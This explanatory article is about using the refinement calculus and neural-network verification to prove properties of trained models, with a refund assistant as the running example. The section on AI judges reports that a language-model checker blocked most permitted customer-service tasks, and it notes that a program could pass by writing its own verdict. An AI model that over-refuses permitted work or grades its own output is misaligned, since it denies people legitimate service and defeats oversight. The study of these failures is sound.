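The first line is ordinary reasoning about software, like the earlier argument about the cash in the drawer. The last line concerns the trained network, and specialised verifiers can sometimes prove it. The middle line links the two. There are no practical methods for proving it, a problem Daggitt and colleagues call the embedding gap. Automatic network verifiers can't handle discrete data or the arbitrary calculations inside e and u. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof with the computer's help, can handle both, but the person would have to write and reason about a property of perhaps tens of thousands of inputs, none of which means anything on its own.

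Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a shifting cross-wind. Let x and y be the current and previous sensor readings of its distance from the centre, and let c(x, y) be the change in sideways velocity that the controller chooses. The car stays on the road if the controller satisfies

|x| ≤ 3.25 ∧ |y| ≤ 3.25 ⇒ |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The network receives positions rescaled from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so its inputs are a = (x + 4)/8 and b = (y + 4)/8. Substituting x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4 turns the requirement into

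0.09375 ≤ a, b ≤ 0.90625 ⇒ 2.75 < f(a, b) + 16a − 8b < 5.25

An engineer can check the first version against the width of the road, but would struggle to spot a mistake in the second. Vehicle does the substitution automatically, and a machine-checked proof covers its translation into queries for the verifier.

Researchers have since applied the approach to larger problems. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) connected Vehicle to four theorem provers and used one to prove that a model of a medical device with a network controller stays safe indefinitely. They treat the network as a single block because its internal values have no meaning that a person could use to split the proof. A developer can therefore relate the two representations at the network's inputs and outputs,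 but not inside it.

Discrete data cause a milder problem. Suppose one input is the answer to "Does the customer have a receipt?", with No as 0 and Yes as 1. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that verification requires much more computation when the permitted values are listed separately, so developers usually allow every value from 0 to 1. This range includes both 0 and 1, so the change weakens the precondition and is a valid refinement step. However, the verifier may then report a failure at 0.97, and the developer has to investigate a counterexample that no customer's answer could produce.

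Vehicle treats a network's inputs and outputs as real numbers, but computers use rounded ones. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a guarantee a verifier has proved for real numbers may fail for rounded ones.

Data refinement is much harder when the inputs are images or text. A specification for a car might require it to brake whenever a pedestrian is within 20 metres, while the network receives only pixel values. Data refinement needs an abstraction function that takes any array of pixels and returns whether it shows a pedestrian, and nobody can write one. The trained network is an attempt to approximate that function. If a developer used the network as the abstraction function, a pedestrian would by definition be whatever the network detects, and the proof would be circular.

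The shop has the same problem with customers' emails. S2 depends on d, the number of days, but a language model may receive the tokens of "I bought it just after Easter", and no formula extracts d from every email a customer might write. Daggitt and colleagues accept in the *Vehicle* paper that their method isn't easily applicable to language or vision, since these fields lack clearly defined correctness criteria. The method works best where other equipment already supplies measurements. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a standard example, an aircraft collision-avoidance network with only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and its angle. Engineers could state nine properties of that network directly.

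The shop can imitate that arrangement by having ordinary software look up v and d by order number and pass only v and d to the network. S2 then applies to the network's inputs. The customer still has to supply the right order number, so some of the difficulty remains, but outside the specification.

### When a judge decides

Suppose the shop also wants every reply to be helpful. No formula over the state defines helpfulness, so the shop asks a person or another language model to decide. The shop can then no longer prove that one postcondition strengthens another. "Very helpful" should imply "helpful", but a judge who answers these as separate questions may say yes to the first and no to the second. The shop can restore the implication by asking for one score out of ten and using two thresholds, because a score of at least 8 is always at least 6. This works only if the shop applies both thresholds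 to the same score.

A judge may also give the same reply different verdicts at different times. A postcondition must be true or false of each final state, so "the judge finds this helpful" doesn't qualify. The developer can fix this by adding the verdict to the state as a variable j and requiring j = pass. The policy's frame must leave j out, or a program could satisfy the specification by writing its own verdict. The new postcondition is precise, but it describes the judge's verdict rather than the customer's experience, so a reply that passes without helping the customer still satisfies it.

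A language model that judges compliance with a written rule can in effect apply a much stricter postcondition than the rule states. Xiao and colleagues tested agents on written procedures from seven kinds of customer service, with a second language model judging each action against the procedure. The agents handled 98% of forbidden tasks correctly but completed only 24% of permitted ones, compared with 91% when their actions weren't checked. With a checker built from formulas instead, they again handled 98% of forbidden tasks correctly and completed 90% of permitted ones.

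Formulas have the opposite weakness of covering only what someone has managed to write down. On 571 recorded agent runs, the formula-based checker missed 13% of the unsafe ones, and Xiao and colleagues found that the missed runs depended more on meaning than on procedure. Another system, which gave a language-model judge examples of earlier cases, did better on the same records. For a requirement such as helpfulness, a judge may be the only grader available, even though the refinement laws no longer apply.

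Song's method combines the two. Code checks whatever it can, such as whether a cited document exists, and a model grades the rest. The verdict is Pass, Fail or Indeterminate. Song counts Indeterminate as a failure for safety rules but leaves indeterminate runs out of the calculation for quality rules, so a stricter grader can produce a higher pass rate. Suppose one grader passes 90 runs out of 100 and fails 10. A stricter grader passes 85 of those 90, fails 3 runs and returns Indeterminate for the other 12. Its reported pass rate is 85/88, or 97%, although it passes fewer runs. Counting every indeterminate run as a failure would give 85% and keep the comparison valid.

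Some requirements written in ordinary language can be turned into formulas. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models translate descriptions of programming tasks into preconditions and postconditions. They considered it unreliable to ask a model directly whether a specification matched its description, so they tested each specification on examples. It had to accept the correct examples, while its precondition had to exclude invalid inputs and its postcondition had to exclude wrong outputs. One task was to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. The first specification wrongly accepted 2 as the answer for the list [1, 2], which showed that the tie-breaking clause was missing.

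The refinement laws would not have caught that mistake, because they compare one specification with another. If S0 leaves out something the shop cares about, a program can refine S0 and still fail to do what the shop needs. With Claude Opus 4.5, the method of Ye and colleagues scored 86.6% on a benchmark for writing specifications, so a person still has good reason to check the specifications it writes.

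### Contracts for AI agents

Several recent formats give AI agents a written contract. Song's format is designed for companies whose models, prompts and policies keep changing. It records the preconditions, the kinds of request covered, the acceptable outcomes, the grading procedure, and limits on time and cost. Each rule has a permanent identifier, so tests can refer to it across versions.

Any outcome in the acceptable class satisfies the contract. In one of Song's examples, a program must allocate 1,300 kilowatts of demand between two data centres with capacities of 1,000 and 500. The first can take any amount from 800 to 1,000, provided the second takes the rest. The grader checks the total and the two limits instead of comparing the answer with one stored solution. S2 similarly allows different refund amounts.

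*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) argues that earlier methods for software contracts don't transfer directly to agents, because agents take their instructions from prompts and run unpredictably. In its framework, an agent satisfies a contract only with a certain probability. The objection to earlier methods holds for the step from the contract to the agent, since a probability of success is subject to the subgroup bound. It doesn't affect comparisons between two written contracts, which don't involve an agent.

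Such comparisons are useful whenever someone edits the document. Let h record whether the assistant has passed a request to a member of staff, and let version 1 of the refund contract be

r, h:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 60, v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v]

The shop now extends the return period to 90 days and promises the full price during the first 14:

r, h:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 90, v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v ∧ (d ≤ 14 ⇒ r = v)]

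This edit is a refinement. The old precondition implies the new one, and the new postcondition contains the old one as its first clause. The new version is also feasible, since r = v always satisfies it. Anyone who relied on version 1 can rely on the new version without rechecking, but the shop needs to retest its existing network, because a network that satisfies version 1 may refund €47 on day 10 for a €50 item.

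A different edit to version 1 lets the assistant pay nothing and pass the request to staff whenever it is unsure:

r, h:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 60, v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v ∨ (h ∧ r = 0)]

This change isn't a refinement, though many people would call it a safety improvement. For a €50 item returned after 12 days, the new contract allows a refund of zero if h is true, while version 1 requires at least €45. A program that updates the customer's balance immediately, assuming the money has arrived, could now go wrong. Version 1 is instead a refinement of the edited contract. A developer who expects to need a way out should therefore include it from the start and remove it later if it proves unnecessary. Song's contracts, for example, state at the outset when the agent must abstain or hand over to a person.

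Readers can see from a version number that the required behaviour has changed, but not whether the new contract refines the old one. Xiao and colleagues present agent contracts that can require approval before a refund and cap its amount. They describe their work as a first step towards refinement between such contracts and leave the rest to future work.

The word "refinement" has a different meaning in some agent contracts. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), a contract refines another if it has a narrower scope, fewer allowed effects, more forbidden effects, tighter budgets and stricter limits on disclosure. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30. If the contract lists the refunds the assistant may make, the shorter period allows fewer of them, so the edit is a refinement. In S2, the period determines which customers the shop must serve.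 Shortening it strengthens the precondition, and a customer who returns an item on day 45 loses a guarantee, so the edit is not a refinement. An assistant could satisfy a limit on refunds by never making any, so before comparing versions, a developer has to decide whether "within 60 days" is a limit on the assistant or an obligation to the customer.

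## Training in place of a derivation

The assignment law allows a developer to replace w:[pre, post] with w := E if pre ⇒ post[E/w]. The law puts no limit on how complicated E may be, so E can be the function f that a trained network computes. For a network with input x, the obligation becomes

for all x, pre(x) ⇒ post(x, f(x))

In the shop, the developer has to prove S2 ⊑ N by showing that

10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 60 ⇒ v − 5 ≤ f(v, d) ≤ v

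This assumes that f always gives the same output for the same input. If the software samples the output, the obligation has to involve probabilities.

Researchers who verify neural networks start from the same formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual contest in which each problem consists of a precondition, a postcondition, a network and a time limit. A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the obligation.

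S2 needs a small adjustment before a verifier can use it, because its postcondition compares the refund with the price, which is an input. The contest's older file format could not express such comparisons. One set of problems works around this with an added connection that copies the inputs to the output. The shop's developer could similarly add a final layer that computes g = f(v, d) − v, and ask the verifier to prove −5 ≤ g ≤ 0.

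The law can still be used to check a program, but it no longer helps the developer find one. In the original derivation, the developer could read r := v off the postcondition. Training adjusts the weights (the network's numerical parameters) to reduce the average error on a set of examples, and no law justifies any of the adjustments. The developer again has to guess a program and verify it afterwards. If the check fails, the verifier may return a counterexample, such as a €170 refund on a €180 item. But as Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *ART*, a counterexample gives no insight into how to repair the network.

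### Applying the sequence law to layers

A network is a sequence of assignments, one per layer, so the sequence law might restore the small steps of a derivation. The developer would choose a condition on each layer's output and prove that each layer establishes the condition the next one needs. Daggitt and colleagues treat a network as a single block because people can't interpret its internal values. Software can still compute conditions on those values, the simplest being an interval for each neuron.

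Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and an output y:

h₁ = relu(2x − 1)

h₂ = relu(1 − 2x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(z, 0), replaces negative numbers with zero. The precondition is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the postcondition is y ≤ 1. The network satisfies this specification because at least one hidden neuron is always zero, so y equals |2x − 1|, which is at most 1 when 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.

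Interval arithmetic cannot prove this in one pass. When x runs from 0 to 1, both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x run from −1 to 1, so each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1. The intermediate condition is therefore

mid: 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1

The first layer establishes mid, but the second layer doesn't satisfy y:[mid, y ≤ 1], because mid allows h₁ and h₂ both to be 1. The best bound that follows from mid is y ≤ 2. No value of x produces h₁ = h₂ = 1, so the failure comes from mid being too weak, not from the network. The weakest condition that would work is wp(y := h₁ + h₂, y ≤ 1), which is h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1. Separate intervals for h₁ and h₂ can't express this condition because it relates the two neurons.

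The case law restores the proof. Its obligation is that every x in the range satisfies x ≤ 1/2 or x ≥ 1/2, which is true. Interval arithmetic then gives:

| | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | 1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| h₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

In both cases y ≤ 1. Both branches run the same network, so the split exists only in the proof.

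Conditions that bound h₁ and h₂ by functions of x can sometimes make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2. Substituting 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x for z gives h₁ ≤ x and h₂ ≤ 1 − x, and adding these gives y ≤ 1. These bounds reflect that h₁ can be large only when h₂ is small. This technique is called linear bound propagation. On larger networks the straight lines also leave gaps, which can accumulate from layer to layer.

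The sequence law therefore applies to a trained network, but only after training, because the intermediate conditions depend on the finished weights. A proof using these conditions shows that the output never exceeds 1, but not why training produced a 2 and a −1.

### Complete verifiers

The split at x = 1/2 works because any ReLU is linear on each side of zero. It outputs 0 when its input is at most zero and the input itself otherwise. Once a verifier has assumed one of these cases for every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard algorithms can decide exactly whether the postcondition holds. A verifier is called complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct yes or no.

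Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs is impossible in practice. Each network in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system that Cordeiro and colleagues use as an example, has 300 ReLUs and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Complete verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of them.

Marabou, which researchers also use to prove conformance within a tolerance, postpones splitting the problem into cases. It first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, then tries to repair any ReLU whose input and output don't match. If repairs to the same ReLU keep failing, it splits into two cases for that ReLU.

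α,β-CROWN starts with linear bounds over the whole input region and adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten them. If the bounds still can't prove the postcondition, it splits the problem in two, for example by assuming that a ReLU's input is negative in one half and positive in the other. It adds each assumption to the calculation of the bounds and discards any part where the postcondition is now proved. The remaining parts are split again. This method is called branch and bound, and a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

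### What verifiers can handle

Thirteen verifiers took part in the July 2026 contest, up from seven a year earlier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN as the 2025 winner. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limit was usually two minutes or less. The table gives its results on six of the 24 sets of problems.

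| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
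| Image classifier, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some properties took days to check and other checks never finished. α,β-CROWN now settles all 186 problems within the time limit, many of them in about two seconds.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, some of which involve changing a single pixel. It failed on 77 of the 200 problems for transformers that had only two or three layers and were less than a thousandth of VGGNet16's size. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear operation than ReLU networks do.

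Of everything in the contest, the sentence filters come closest to a language application. Another model turns each sentence into a vector, and the small network decides, for instance, whether a customer is asking if the chatbot is human. Each precondition is a box containing the vectors of a sentence and its paraphrases. The designers had trained the filters to resist attacks within these boxes, yet α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of the properties. Some of the counterexamples may be points in a box that no sentence produces, like the receipt answer of 0.97.

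A proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. One contestant, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, though it reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. A faulty verifier could do well on that set because the designers had removed most problems with a known counterexample. The organisers eventually want every verifier to supply a proof that other software can check, which would matter more if AI starts writing the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI programming assistant Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second with no penalties.

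Rounding makes some answers ambiguous. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property that another refuted, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the precondition exactly. If its output met the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the verifier still got full points, but the organisers did not count the result as evidence against another verifier's proof.

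### The distance to language models

Qwen3-235B, the model in Thinking Machines Lab's repeatability test, has 235 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as VGGNet16 and three million times as many as the vision transformers in the contest.

The operations in a language model add to the difficulty caused by its size. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains that two standard components, softmax and LayerNorm, use exponentials and divisions, which linear arithmetic can't represent exactly. Splitting each ReLU into two cases therefore no longer reduces the network to linear formulas. Bound propagation still never certifies a false claim, but it may fail to certify a true one.

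The bounds can be very loose. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) tested them on part of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Bound propagation adds up the worst case of each operation, even when those cases can't all occur together, which is also why it gave y ≤ 2 in the small example. Optimising the bounds further made little difference. A tighter method took a median of 10 to 22 seconds per calculation, compared with less than a second for bound propagation.

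Researchers have certified a few properties of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGGNet16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked whether the model's next token stays the same when the numbers representing the input change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, which the researchers chose after a factor of 1.5 produced some false certificates. The larger factor produced none in 450 tests, but the guarantee then rests partly on testing. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a mechanism for closing quotation marks at the scale of GPT-2, but the researchers had built that mechanism themselves rather than taking the one GPT-2 had learned.

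All of this concerns small changes to an input or one narrow behaviour. A refund assistant that writes its answers as text would need a proof covering every message a customer might send and every token of the reply.

### Putting the proof obligation into training

A developer can also train the network in a way that makes the proof more likely to succeed. Training already reduces the loss, a number that measures errors on examples. Certified training also reduces a second number, which measures how far the network is from satisfying its proof obligation.

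*ART* was an early method of this kind for general specifications. The correctness loss of a single output is its distance to the nearest output that the postcondition allows. ART calculates bounds on the outputs for a whole region of inputs and takes the largest correctness loss within those bounds. If this worst-case loss is zero, the network satisfies its specification throughout the region, because every real output lies within the bounds.

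Suppose the bounds show that, for returns priced between €178 and €180, the shop's network refunds between €6.20 less than the price and €0.30 more. S2 allows from €5 less to the exact price, so the worst-case loss is €1.20. Training can reduce this loss by changing the weights. The developer can also split the region into smaller ones, which may tighten the bounds without changing the weights. Lin and colleagues call this splitting "abstraction refinement". In the refinement calculus, it is an application of the case law.

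Their worked example is a car that must not ignore objects in front of it that are stationary or approaching. The network takes an object's relative speed s and its angle θ, and produces a score for Report and a score for Ignore. The property is

0 ≤ s ≤ 5 ∧ 0.5 ≤ θ ≤ 2.5 ⇒ Report > Ignore

Before training, the property was false, since an object with s = 4 and θ = 1 scored 1.5 for Report and 5.25 for Ignore. The interval bounds were −4.25 to 6.25 for Report and 0.125 to 7.625 for Ignore, which allowed Ignore to lead by up to 11.875. Halving the range of each input gave four regions, and the largest lead the bounds allowed in any of them was 9.125, so part of the original figure came from loose bounds. After 11 rounds of training and splitting, the loss was zero in all 76 regions, which proved the property for the trained network.

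Lin and colleagues then tried ART on ACAS Xu. Earlier work had found that 36 of its 45 networks violated at least one safety property. The original training data weren't public, so they generated inputs at random and used the original networks' outputs as labels. ART produced provably safe replacements for all 36. Without splitting, it succeeded for 94%.

The loss in accuracy was hard to measure, because a test set labelled by an unsafe network may count unsafe answers as correct. The nine networks without known violations allowed a fairer comparison. ART's replacements for these were all provably safe and agreed with the originals on 96.25% of test inputs on average.

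ART did less well on a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The original network satisfied 328 of 500 safety properties and was 99.87% accurate. ART raised the number satisfied to 481, but accuracy fell to 96.83% and the correctness loss never reached zero.

For eight of the ACAS Xu networks, Lin and colleagues also tried finding counterexamples, adding them to the training data and retraining. This failed to enforce the properties in most cases. Correcting the output at one point doesn't stop the network from violating the property nearby, whereas the worst-case loss covers the whole region.

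If the loss reaches zero, the developer has both a program and a proof, as at the end of a derivation. But nothing guarantees that it will. A loss that stays above zero could mean that the training was poor, that the bounds are loose, or that the specification is infeasible.

A feasible specification can also be impossible for this kind of network to satisfy. Suppose the shop requires r = v when d ≤ 30 and r = v − 5 when d > 30, and the verifier treats d as a real number. The specification is feasible because each state has exactly one acceptable refund, which an ordinary if-statement can compute. But a ReLU network's output changes continuously, so it can't drop by €5 the moment d passes 30. S2 avoids the problem because it allows r = v for every return, which a ReLU network can compute exactly.

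### The cost in accuracy today

Most current work on certified training concerns images. The usual property is that the network still labels a test image correctly when each pixel changes by up to ε. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves this.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that were among the best of their kind. The networks were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss from interval bounds with a loss on deliberately altered images. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

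| Images and permitted change ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
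| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Ordinary training, often with larger networks, gives an accuracy above 95% on CIFAR-10. The table shows that accuracy falls further below this as the guarantee gets stronger. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 strengthens the guarantee by weakening the precondition, and the accuracy of the standard-width network falls by 26 percentage points.

The downside was much smaller for ACAS Xu, and one likely reason is that it has only five inputs. Halving the range of each input gives 32 regions, while doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image would give 2³⁰⁷². Image networks therefore have to satisfy the property with much looser bounds.

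Some of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy may come from checks the verifier did not finish. At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network appears less robust than the standard one, with 60.3% of images certified compared with 66.0%. If every unfinished check had ended in a proof, the wide network would lead by 74.6% to 72.6%. Ladner and colleagues conclude that verification time is becoming a major obstacle, since a better network is of little use if its verification cannot be completed.

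Like any guarantee about small regions around known inputs, a certificate for a test image does not extend to a new photograph.

### Policies that act repeatedly

The assignment law covers a single output. A policy that controls a robot or a vehicle runs in a loop, and it may still reach a dangerous state after many steps even if each output is safe on its own. The loop law requires an invariant, which nobody can find by inspecting the weights. Policy predicate abstraction is a method for finding one automatically.

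The method takes a list of conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1, and groups states that satisfy exactly the same ones into one abstract state. The software draws an arrow from abstract state A to abstract state B if the policy's chosen action can lead from at least one state in A to B. Each arrow requires a query about the network, and Marabou answers many of these. If no sequence of arrows leads from a starting state to an unsafe one, the reachable abstract states together form an invariant, and the policy is safe for any number of steps.

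The software begins by grouping states using a single condition, which says whether a state is unsafe. A path through these groups to an unsafe state may not correspond to any real behaviour. For example, one real state in group A might lead to group B, while the policy only ever reaches a different state in A. The software then adds a condition that separates the two states and tries again.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the method to actions with random results. The policy always chooses the same action in the same state, but a block, for instance, may fall with a known probability. Some actions also involve demonic choice. A policy is safe if the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays within a stated limit for every starting state, however the demonic choices are resolved.

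A counterexample is now usually a set of paths instead of a single path. Suppose the risk limit is 0.3 and the software finds two paths to an unsafe state, each with a probability of 0.2, for a total of 0.4. If one path is possible only when x starts at 3 or less, and the other only when x starts above 3, no single starting state has a risk of 0.4. The software has to detect this and add the condition x ≤ 3.

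Vinzent and colleagues tested 32 combinations of policy and task. The tasks involved stacking blocks, sliding puzzle tiles and delivering packages, and the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The software narrowed down the probability of an unsafe outcome step by step, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. It finished in 16 cases. The worst-case probability of an unsafe outcome was at least 0.95 in ten of these and between 0.17 and 0.41 in the other six. In ten of the unfinished cases, the software established only that the probability was at least 0.1.

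The analysis took much longer for larger networks. For one task with four blocks, it took 18 seconds with 16 neurons per layer, 33 seconds with 32, and just over two hours with 64. A filter that prevents the policy from choosing impossible actions made training easier but verification harder, and 9 of the 13 cases with a filter ran out of time or memory. The specialised method still did far better than five general-purpose tools for checking probabilistic systems, which between them solved one of the 32 cases.

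## When the output is only approximately right

If the shop's rule were r = v, the program r := v would satisfy it and almost no trained network would. A network might refund €49.98 on a €50 item. Ordinary refinement gives a yes-or-no answer, so it can't distinguish this network from one that refunds nothing.

Researchers faced this problem before they tried to verify networks. *Weighted Modal Transition Systems* (2012) calls yes/no refinement too "fragile" for specifications that contain quantities, such as time limits, and replaces it with a distance that is zero when refinement is exact. In *A Semantics for Approximate Program Transformations* (2013), Westbrook and Chaudhuri studied changes that make a program faster but less accurate. They wanted developers to prove an error bound once for each change, rather than for every program they apply it to.

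### Conformance within a tolerance

The most direct attempt to extend refinement to neural networks comes from the University of York. Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, replace one part of a robot's software with a network and ask whether the network can do the same job. They consider refinement alone inadequate because a network's outputs can contain errors. In their definition, P conforms to Q within ε when

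Approx(ε, Q) ⊑ P

Approx(ε, Q) is a more permissive version of Q. Wherever Q can output a value y, Approx(ε, Q) can output anything from y − ε to y + ε. For the refund rule,

Approx(ε, S2) = r:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 60, v − 5 − ε ≤ r ≤ v + ε]

If ε is zero, conformance is ordinary refinement. The full definition also specifies which channels the tolerance applies to, and everything the program sends on other channels must be exact.

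### Reactive contracts

A robot's controller exchanges messages with other components for as long as the robot is on, so a specification that mentions only starting and final states isn't enough. The York group uses reactive contracts, which have three parts. The precondition describes when the program is certain not to run forever without responding. The pericondition describes the program while it is waiting, including the messages it has exchanged so far and those it would refuse. The postcondition describes the complete exchange and the final state. To refine a contract, a developer weakens the precondition and strengthens the other two parts.

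A network's precondition is true, because the network always finishes its calculation. Its pericondition requires it to accept each input that hasn't yet arrived and then to offer its outputs. Without this requirement, a network with perfect arithmetic could still block the robot by refusing an input. The postcondition requires the outputs to be the values that the weights produce from those inputs.

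The method covers controllers that read all their inputs, send all their outputs and then start again with no memory of the previous cycle. A proof of conformance for one cycle therefore extends to the whole run.

### From conformance to a bound on error

A network verifier can't reason about messages and refusals, so Attala and colleagues proved a theorem that removes them. Let f be the function the network computes. The network conforms within ε if, for every input x and every output y that the original controller permits for x,

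|f(x) − y| ≤ ε

If the original controller computes a function F, the network only has to stay within ε of F. This condition is much stricter than necessary when the specification allows a range of outputs. For example, S2 permits a refund of either v or v − 5. If the controller gives one and the network gives the other, the condition fails for any ε below 5, even though both refunds satisfy S2 exactly. The theorem is therefore most useful for specifications that allow only one correct output for each input.

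Another theorem turns this bound into questions for the verifier Marabou. It applies when F is monotonic and each input has a limited range. The developer divides each range into intervals, which splits the possible inputs into boxes. Suppose F increases with every input, and let a and b be the lowest and highest corners of a box. Every x in the box then satisfies F(a) ≤ F(x) ≤ F(b), so it is enough to prove

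F(b) − ε ≤ f(x) ≤ F(a) + ε

Marabou searches each box for a violation. If it finds none in any box, the network conforms. No network can pass in a box where F(b) − F(a) is more than 2ε, so a smaller tolerance needs narrower intervals. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 100 intervals per input, two inputs give 10,000 boxes and five would give ten billion.

Marabou can't search for an error strictly greater than ε, so it searches for an error of at least ε + δ, where δ is a tiny positive number. The proof therefore shows only that the error is below ε + δ, rather than at most ε.

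### The Segway controller

The group's case study is a Segway, a two-wheeled robot that has to keep itself upright. One part of its software calculates a correction from the current error e in the robot's angle and the change c in that error:

correction = P × e + D × c

where P and D are constants. Attala and colleagues replaced this part with a network that has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output neuron. They scaled all values to lie between 0 and 1, used 100 intervals and set δ to 10⁻⁶. Marabou then proved the error bound for ε = 0.085. The theorem prover Isabelle supplied the argument that this bound implies conformance.

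In an earlier paper, *Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks*, Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock proved that, in the original software, both motor speeds equal P times the angle if P is the only non-zero constant and the angle is within its limits. With the network in place, the motor speeds match that value only within a tolerance.

The example is a useful test of the method, but the network has no practical advantage. One line of ordinary code can compute the correction exactly, while the network may be wrong by 8.5% of the scale.

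The network is also a fixed function, so the tolerance covers error, not randomness. *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) uses a model checker to confirm that the model of the network is deterministic, even though its neurons can work in parallel. If the correction is 0.05 too high for some input, it is 0.05 too high every time that input occurs. If a policy's output could vary for the same input, the definition would require every possible output to be within ε, however unlikely.

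### Tightening the specification first

A policy can conform to S2 within a tolerance and still violate properties that S2 guarantees. For example, if the shop's network conforms within €2, it may refund €52 on a €50 item. If the cash drawer held exactly €50, it would then be €2 short, although every true refinement of S2 would have left it at zero or above.

The developer can avoid this by making the specification stricter before allowing the tolerance:

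T = r:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 60, v − 5 + ε ≤ r ≤ v − ε]

This is an ordinary strengthening of the postcondition, so S2 ⊑ T. Widening T by ε restores both original limits, so Approx(ε, T) is S2. A network that conforms to T within ε therefore refines S2 exactly.

T is feasible only if its lower limit is no higher than its upper limit:

v − 5 + ε ≤ v − ε, which means ε ≤ 2.5

With ε = 3, the refund would have to be at least v − 2 and at most v − 3. No program can satisfy both conditions, but the law for strengthening a postcondition still permits the step. Every network would pass the York error bound, because the bound compares the network with every permitted output, and here there are none. This can't happen when the specification is a working controller, which always has an output, but a developer who writes the specification by hand has to check feasibility separately.

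For ε = 2, T requires v − 3 ≤ r ≤ v − 2. The developer can choose the middle of this range and refine T to r := v − 2.5, then train a network N to imitate that assignment with an error of at most €2. Its refunds satisfy

v − 4.5 ≤ r ≤ v − 0.5

so a customer returning a €50 item receives between €45.50 and €49.50. This satisfies S2 with €0.50 to spare on each side.

The argument relies on a theorem from the York work. If P ⊑ Q and R conforms to Q within ε, then R conforms to P within ε. Here P is T, Q is the assignment and R is the network N. Since N conforms to the assignment within €2, it also conforms to T within €2, and therefore S2 ⊑ N.

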